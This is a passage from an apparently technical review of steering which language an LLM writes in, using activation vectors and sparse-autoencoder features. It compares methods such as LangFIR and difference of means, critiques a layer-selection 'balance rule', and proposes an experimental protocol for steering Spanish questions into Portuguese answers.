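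A steering strength means little without knowing how large the model's activations are. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the best strengths for LangFIR and the difference of means were between 2.5 and 10 on Llama 3.1 8B, and either 1,000 or 10,000 on Gemma 3 4B. Both methods scale their vectors to length 1 before multiplying by the strength, so the most likely reason for the gap is that Gemma's activations are much longer.

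Activation growth may not fully explain why early layers need a weaker push than late ones. An early push also passes through more of the layers that follow, which can strengthen the language signal or be disrupted by the push. *CLaS-Bench* proposes that late layers hold language in a more modular form, which can change without disturbing anything else. To separate these explanations, one could set the strength at every layer to the same fraction of the average activation's length there. If early layers still needed a weaker push relative to that length, growth would not be enough to explain the difference. If late layers still kept the text coherent under a push of equal relative size, that would support the modularity explanation.

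Chou and colleagues come closest to such a test, because the change they make at each layer equals the measured difference between the two languages there. With that scaling, mid-to-late layers worked best. The early layers' advantage in *CLaS-Bench* may therefore owe much to its fixed-length vectors, but the comparison is weak evidence because Chou and colleagues changed a single feature in Gemma 2, while *CLaS-Bench* used a whole language vector in Llama.

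### Two verdicts on sparse autoencoders

*CLaS-Bench* gives SAE steering half the score of the difference of means, while Wong and colleagues report that their SAE method is the best of all. The first thing to notice is that they are judging different methods. The benchmark takes the difference between two languages' average feature activations and uses all of it. LangFIR keeps only the few features that are specific to the target language. Wong and colleagues tested both, and multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU to get these scores:

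| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Difference of means in SAE features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| LDA | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| Request naming the language | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

The scores average twelve languages over three datasets, and LangFIR's lead on Llama depends on whether the average includes its zeros. LangFIR scored zero for Czech, Turkish, Chinese and Dutch on one dataset, Tatoeba, and the paper's averages leave those scores out. Counting them lowers LangFIR's average on Llama to 21.7, slightly below the difference of means and LDA. The zeros may mean that no feature passed the filter, since the setting chosen for Tatoeba was the strictest one. If so, LangFIR sometimes finds nothing to steer with, which is still a practical problem. LangFIR keeps its lead on both Gemma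 models, though the lead is tiny on the smaller one.

LangFIR's gain on Gemma 3 4B comes from better text. It produced the right language less often than the difference of means, 72.2% of the time against 85.3%, but its BLEU was 34.9 against 27.1. BLEU covers only the successful outputs, so the two scores are computed on different sets of sentences, and a method that rarely succeeds can still score high. PCA had the highest BLEU of any method on Llama, 44.4, with a success rate of 5.8%. The search for steering strength, which moved in factors of ten, also selected 1,000 for LangFIR and 10,000 for the difference of means, so stronger steering may account for some of the latter's lower quality.

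The second row from the SAE is harder to explain, because in theory it should be nearly the same as the difference of means. The decoder is linear, apart from a constant that cancels, so decoding the difference between average feature activations gives the difference between the average reconstructions:

W_dec (f̄_target − f̄_source) = mean x̂_target − mean x̂_source

If the SAE reconstructs activations well in both languages, this is the ordinary language vector. The two methods score almost the same on the Gemma models. On Llama, their scores differ more in both studies, even though the studies used different SAEs. *CLaS-Bench* suggests that the reconstruction loses information, or that the SAE's training data covered some languages poorly.

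Yet LangFIR steers Llama with the same SAEs that work so badly with the full difference, so those SAEs must contain directions for the languages. It seems more likely that the full difference also includes many other features, whose errors don't cancel between languages, and that these outweigh the useful ones. Wong and colleagues found something similar when they skipped their filtering step and used every feature that was consistently active on the target language. The success rate fell about eighteenfold, even after they retuned the layer and strength. With the filter, a single feature was enough to produce most of the effect.

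The choice of layers and languages probably doesn't explain the benchmark's low score for SAE steering. The benchmark could test SAEs at only five layers, but these included layer 20, where the ordinary difference of means does best. It also included languages that Wong and colleagues left out, such as Tibetan and Maltese, but on the twelve languages they tested, its scores still average 44.5 for the SAE method and 94.2 for the difference of means. However, 42.3 may not be the SAE method's best result, because according to the benchmark's text it worked best at a strength of 15, while the list of chosen settings gives 5.

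SAE features can also be used to decide when to steer. Deng and colleagues add an ordinary language vector only at steps where the source language's features are active. The aim is to stop steering once the model is writing the target language. In Wong and colleagues' version, which steers one layer instead of the original three, this restriction made little difference on Llama (22.6 with it, 22.2 without) and more than halved the score on Gemma 3 4B (10.8 with it, 23.9 without).

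No steering method in the table works as well as a prompt that names the language. Wong and colleagues got a different result when they gave the models an English passage and a question about it, and asked for the answer in another language. The request alone had an average F1 (here, word overlap with the correct answer) of 10.8, lower than every steering method. LangFIR scored 19.4 and the difference of means 18.9. With the request alone, the models nearly always answered in English, which the researchers attribute to the influence of the long English passage. These were base models without instruction tuning, so they were less likely than a chatbot to follow the request. On this task the full SAE difference scored 22.5 on Gemma 3 4B, ahead of both LangFIR and the difference of means, so the ranking of the SAE methods also changes with the model and the task.

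## Choosing a layer for an intervention

Most steering studies choose a layer by trying several and keeping the best, or by following a rule of thumb such as "middle to late". *Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes calculating the layer in advance from the model's activations alone. It argues that steering needs both structure shared across languages, which keeps the model's writing fluent, and differences between languages, which let the intervention favour one of them. The best layers should therefore be those that balance the two.

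### The balance rule

For each of N languages, the method computes a language vector at every layer, the mean activation on that language minus the mean on all the others. It then correlates every pair of vectors, which gives an N × N table with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table show how the variation among the vectors divides between independent directions, and they always add up to N. The largest eigenvalue's share is the alignment score (the paper calls it multilinguality), and whatever is left is separability:

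f = λ_max / N

s = 1 − f

The rule selects layers where alignment and separability are both 0.5, and it interpolates if they reach that value between two layers. The paper plots them as two intersecting curves, but the curves are mirror images, so the plot contains only one measurement. The paper describes 0.5 as a working definition of balance, which may not be the best cut-off.

How similar must the vectors be to reach 0.5? If every pair has the same positive correlation r, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (N − 1)r, so

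f = (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

Setting f to 0.5 gives r = (N − 2) / (2(N − 1)):

| Number of languages | Correlation needed for balance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 |
| 21 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 0.495 |

The threshold therefore depends on how many languages the researcher includes. At a layer where every pair of languages has a correlation of 0.4, alignment is 0.52 with five languages and 0.43 with 21. These values fall on opposite sides of the balance point, even though the model is the same.

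### What the alignment score measures

This calculation assumes that all the vectors can correlate positively, which the paper's own definition rules out. According to its appendix, each vector is one language's mean minus the pooled mean of the others. If every language has equal weight, and μ̄ is the average of all N means, then

v_i = μ_i − (1 / (N − 1)) Σ μ_j = (N / (N − 1)) (μ_i − μ̄), summed over every language j other than i

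These vectors add up to zero, so if some languages lie on one side along the dominant direction, others must lie on the opposite side. A large first eigenvalue is therefore a sign of one dominant contrast between groups of languages, not of a component that all the languages share, since the subtraction has removed any such component. The same holds if some languages contribute more text than others, because a weighted sum of the vectors is then zero.

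For example, suppose one coordinate separates Latin script from Cyrillic, with Spanish and Portuguese at −x and Russian and Bulgarian at x. A second coordinate is 1 for Spanish and −1 for Portuguese, and a third is 1 for Russian and −1 for Bulgarian. With cosines, which are almost the same as correlations when there are thousands of coordinates, alignment is x²/(x² + 1) for x ≥ 1. At x = 1, alignment is 0.5, so the layer is balanced. At x = 3, alignment is 0.9 and separability has fallen to 0.1, even though the scripts are three times as far apart and the languages within each pair are as distinct as before.

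Script could matter in the paper's language set, since 14 of its 21 languages use the Latin alphabet. The signs in the first eigenvector would show which languages lie on each side of the dominant contrast, so anyone who uses the rule should check them.

Very small sets of languages give odd results. With two languages, the vectors are exact opposites, so alignment is always 1 and no layer can be balanced. With three, alignment is at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when the languages are equally far apart. Such a layer would count as balanced, while a layer that separates 21 languages just as evenly would have an alignment of 0.05.

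The choice of baseline also affects alignment. When equally spaced languages are all measured from English, they correlate at 0.5, which makes alignment 0.525 for the other 20. The same arrangement of languages would then be almost exactly balanced. Correlations also ignore distance, so separability can be high at a layer where the languages barely differ.

So the score doesn't measure what the paper's explanation requires. The layers it selects could still be good for steering, but experiments would have to show that.

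### The test on 21 languages

*Multilingual Steering by Design* applied the rule to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Gemma has 42 layers, and its alignment curve in the residual stream crosses 0.5 near layers 14 and 23 (relative depths of 0.33 and 0.55). Llama's balance point is layer 15, and the paper treats layers 13 to 15 (0.41 to 0.47) as the balanced region.

To test whether these layers are good for steering, the researchers gave the models an English sentence and a request to translate it, with the request written in one of 20 other languages. The request implied a translation into the language it was written in, but the researchers steered the model towards a different one. For example, they asked in Chinese and steered towards Russian. They averaged the results over all pairs of different request and target languages, so the vector always had to override the language implied by the prompt.

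They did the steering in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder. They encoded the activation, added a multiple α of the difference between the target language's mean features and those of the other languages, decoded the result and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. Since the decoder is linear, this comes to

h′ = h + α W_dec w

where w is the difference in mean features. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language and the score on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. "Multi" means an SAE trained on all 21 languages, and "English" means one trained on English alone:

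| Model | Layer | Selected by the rule | Right language, multi | Right language, English | COMET, multi | COMET, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | No | 54.2 | 68.8 | 39.8 | 36.6 |
| | 13 | Yes | 58.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 60.4 |
| | 15 | Yes | 57.0 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| | 19 | No | 24.1 | 21.3 | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| | 25 | No | 0.1 | 0.6 | 11.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
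| | 14 | Yes | 54.4 | 52.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| | 23 | Yes | 24.3 | 21.7 | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| | 32 | No | 17.1 | 13.2 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| | 40 | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

The best COMET score in each model is at a selected layer, which supports the rule. But only five layers per model have raw scores, and the rule selects two of them in each model. Picking two of the five at random would include the best layer 40% of the time in one model and 16% of the time in both. In Gemma, the tested layers closest to 14 are 6 and 23, so we don't know whether layer 10 or 18 would have done better. A much simpler rule, such as choosing a layer between a third and halfway through the model, would fit the results equally well.

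The rule also can't rank the layers that satisfy it. In Gemma, layers 14 and 23 are equally balanced, but steering at layer 23 succeeded less than half as often.

The best layer also depends on the measure. In Llama, interventions with the English-only SAEs produced the right language most often at layer 6, but the translations there were poor. COMET compares meanings using a multilingual model, so a good translation into the wrong language can still score well. That probably explains the high COMET score at layer 19, where only about a quarter of the outputs were in the right language.

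Perhaps the biggest limitation is the steering strength, α. After preliminary experiments, the researchers fixed it at 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma at every layer. The paper doesn't mention scaling w to length 1, so as written the formula adds 5 or 100 times the measured difference between languages. COMET scores were below 10 at Gemma's layers 6 and 40, so the text there had probably broken down, and a lower strength might have worked. *CLaS-Bench* found that the best strength changes with depth, so a comparison at one strength shows only which layers suit that strength.

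For someone who controls the prompt, writing it in the desired output language is easier than steering. Without steering, Llama translated into the language of the request 91% of the time, with a COMET score of 83.6, and Gemma did so 76% of the time, with a score of 85.1. These figures aren't directly comparable with the steering results, because the prompt was already in the desired output language. Still, they suggest that a user who wants Russian would get better results by asking in Russian than by asking in Chinese and steering.

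### Training SAEs on several languages

The paper also proposes training SAEs on multilingual text, since an SAE trained only on English is unlikely to learn directions for other languages. To isolate the effect of the data, the researchers trained two sets of SAEs with the same design and settings, one on English Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text from each of 21 languages. They describe each dataset as 2.1 billion tokens, but 30,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens come to about 123 million, the figure in the paper's section on computing costs. That would be only about 6 million tokens per language for the multilingual SAEs.

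The paper concludes that multilingual SAEs consistently beat English-only ones in both models, on language accuracy and on quality. The table supports this for Gemma, but the gains are small, at most 4 percentage points in accuracy and 3 points on COMET. In Llama, multilingual SAEs had better COMET scores at four of the five layers but produced the right language less often at four of the five, trailing by more than 14 points at layer 6.

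English-only SAEs work surprisingly well. English Wikipedia may contain some text in other languages, in names, titles and quotations. Or the intervention may work without a dedicated SAE feature for Portuguese. If a combination of features learned from English happens to reconstruct the average difference between Portuguese and other languages, adding that combination will push the model towards Portuguese.

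Both sets did much better at translation than Llama Scope, the open-source SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which produced the right language at most 2.4% of the time. The results against Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, are mixed. At layer 14, the multilingual SAEs scored higher on translation, with a COMET score of 73.6 against 61.8. But when the models summarised 108 English articles in one of five languages, Gemma Scope produced the right language more often at the same layer (57.7% against 48.3%) and scored higher on similarity of meaning.

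### Keeping a language and changing it

The best layer also depends on whether the vector reinforces the prompt's language or replaces it. In Llama, when the vector's language matched the prompt's, the gains in quality grew steadily with depth. When the languages differed, the gains peaked near the balanced layers. According to the paper, later layers hold more language-specific information, which is enough to reinforce the language already in use. Changing the language requires a layer where the model can still express the same content in another language.

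In Gemma, switching again worked best near the balanced layers, but reinforcement worked best in early layers, where separability is high according to the paper. Reinforcement therefore seems to work best in layers with high separability in both models, so the late layers that worked best in Llama may not be the best choice in other models.

These curves show gains over the open-source SAEs rather than raw scores. If steering with Llama Scope damages text more in later layers, the gain would rise with depth even if the new SAEs performed equally well in every layer. The difference between reinforcing and switching is still a good reason to test them separately.

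### Steering without a balance point

In Llama Scope's feature space, separability stays low at every layer and alignment never falls to 0.5, so the rule selects no layer for steering. *Multilingual Steering by Design* reports that steering fails whenever separability approaches zero, and suggests that Llama Scope's English-heavy training data and its design have merged the features for different languages.

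The low separability correctly predicts that steering this model with the full difference between mean features, as in the rule's test, will work badly. But Wong and colleagues steered it well with the same SAEs by keeping only the few features that LangFIR selects, so SAEs can have usable directions for individual languages even when separability is low.

A few very active features could explain both results. Suppose each language has its own feature with a mean activation of 1, and one unrelated feature, perhaps for punctuation, is 10 above average in half of the languages and 10 below average in the rest. The unrelated feature then accounts for about 99% of each vector's squared length. Alignment is about 0.99 and separability about 0.01, even though every language has its own feature. Adding the full difference would mostly change the unrelated feature, while LangFIR could discard that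 feature and keep the language's own.

The training data is probably not the main cause of the failure, because the paper's own English-only SAEs produced the right language about 60% of the time at layers 13 and 15. A difference in design or scale seems more likely. One way to check is to recompute separability without the features that LangFIR's filter rejects. If separability rises sharply, the language directions were already present.

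### Comparing the rule with a search

The alternative to the rule is to test the layers directly. These are the choices that different methods lead to in Llama 3.1 8B (or its instruction-tuned version, for *CLaS-Bench*):

| How the layer is chosen | Layers |
|---|---|
| Balance rule, residual stream | 13–15 |
| Search for LangFIR on three datasets | 18, 18, 12 |
| Same search for the difference of means | 18, 18, 21 |
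| Same search for LDA | 15, 12, 15 |
| Same search for the full difference in SAE features | 24, 31, 31 |
| *CLaS-Bench* search for the difference of means | 20 |
| Lowest similarity between language vectors in *CLaS-Bench* | 22–32 |

*Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that the best depth is a property of the model rather than of a particular SAE. Searches by Wong and colleagues give this some support, because the best layer for a given method changed little between datasets. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, they selected layer 19 for LangFIR and layer 23 for the difference of means on all three datasets. But the best layer differed between methods in the same model. The balance rule gives layers close to those selected for LDA but several layers too early for the difference of means.

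A search is also limited by the layers and languages it covers. Wong and colleagues tested seven depths from 0.4 to 1, because earlier work had found language-specific structure mainly in later layers. When the search selected layer 12, the earliest option in Llama, an even earlier layer might have been better. They also tuned the settings on only four languages (Chinese, Spanish, French and German). With those settings, LangFIR's combined score on Llama averaged 4.5 for Vietnamese and 2.7 for Dutch, compared with 19.7 and 23.7 for the difference of means. The researchers suspect that SAE quality and the tuning on four languages both contribute to such weak results. The balance rule has a similar drawback, because it gives the same layers for every target language.

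A search doesn't take much compute. Testing seven layers at six strengths, with 20 sentences in each of four languages, takes 3,360 short outputs, and covering all 32 layers of Llama would take 15,360. The rule could save more compute when every layer needs a new SAE. Each SAE took about three hours to train on a single high-end GPU, so 32 of them would take about 96 hours. Since the rule works on ordinary activations, a researcher could use it to decide which three or four SAEs to train first.

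Choosing the layer with the highest separation is even simpler but has the worst record. In *CLaS-Bench*, the layer where the languages separate most wasn't the best one for the difference of means in either model. In the test of the balance rule, steering at Llama's layer 25 failed almost completely, though weaker steering might have worked better. Separation is more useful for ruling layers out. If a language vector doesn't separate two languages on new text, it probably isn't good for switching between them.

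### A protocol for a small experiment

Suppose a researcher wants a model with 32 layers to answer Spanish questions in Portuguese. The task is hard because the languages are similar, but they share an alphabet, so a change of script can't be mistaken for a change of language. The first step is to write down the goal, including the language of the prompt, because keeping a Portuguese conversation in Portuguese may require a different layer. The researcher should also note which layers the balance rule predicts and what would count as failure, such as an intervention that works no better than simply asking the model for Portuguese.

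The researcher next screens the layers, using 500 of 1,000 parallel sentences to compute the language vector at each layer and the other 500 for testing. Both versions of a sentence go in the same half. Projecting the test sentences onto the vector and computing the Fisher ratio shows whether the vector separates the languages on new text. Most layers will probably pass this test, and all that pass should stay in the experiment, because the ratio poorly predicts how well steering works. The researcher should also record the average length of the activations at each layer. Testing the balance rule would require parallel sentences in more languages, such as the paper's 21.

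Layer and strength then need to vary together. A reasonable first grid has every fourth layer from 4 to 28 and strengths of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% of the average activation length at that layer. Using percentages corrects for differences in scale between layers. Testing each of the 35 combinations on 20 questions requires 700 answers. If the best combination is at the edge of the grid, the researcher should extend the grid. Otherwise, the researcher should test the layers next to the best one.

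With only 20 questions and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the best combination in the search may have scored highest by chance. Several neighbouring layers that all do well are a safer choice than one isolated peak. The final test should use new questions. The 70 questions in *CLaS-Bench* already exist in Spanish and Portuguese, so 20 could be used for the search and the other 50 for the final test. With 50 questions, the standard error is still almost 6 points, too large to distinguish two methods that differ by 5.

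The final test should include several comparisons:

| Condition | What it checks |
|---|---|
| No intervention | How often the model answers in Portuguese anyway |
| A request for Portuguese, written in Spanish, Portuguese and English | Whether steering is better than asking |
| Several random directions at the same layer and strength | Whether any push of that size has the same effect |
| The difference between the means of two random halves of the sentences, scaled to the same length | Whether a direction along which activations normally vary has the same effect |
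| The language vector for French | Whether the effect is specific to Portuguese |

Random directions alone are too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it mostly misses the few directions the model is sensitive to. The difference between random halves is a stricter control because it comes from real activations. The researcher should mix Spanish and Portuguese sentences and put equal numbers of each language in both halves, so that the language cancels out. For a fair comparison, a researcher who has tried 35 settings for the vector should also try several wordings of the request.

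Language and quality need separate scores. An automatic language identifier can give a first count of the answers in each language, and letters that normally appear in only one of the two (ñ in Spanish, ã and õ in Portuguese) help with doubtful cases. Another model can grade quality using the scale in *CLaS-Bench*, where 0 is unrelated or gibberish, 1 is partly relevant and 2 is clearly relevant and coherent. It should grade every answer, including those in the wrong language, so that a method can't look better by producing the right language only on easy questions.

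The researcher should also read some of the answers, because a text can be fluent and relevant but wrong. In one example from *Multilingual Steering by Design*, the model was asked in Spanish to summarise an English article about the British prime minister calling an early election, and the steering vector pushed it towards Arabic. The summary was in Arabic and on topic, but it put the election in May instead of on 8 June, the date in the reference summary. A language identifier would count this as a success, and a grader that checks only relevance might too.

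A combined score is useful for choosing a setting, but settings that fail in very different ways can have similar scores. Suppose one setting produces Portuguese 95% of the time with a relevance of 40, and another produces it 45% of the time with a relevance of 85. Their harmonic means are 56 and 59. The intervention is probably too strong in the first setting and too weak in the second, so the researcher should try a lower strength at the first setting's layer and a higher one at the second's.
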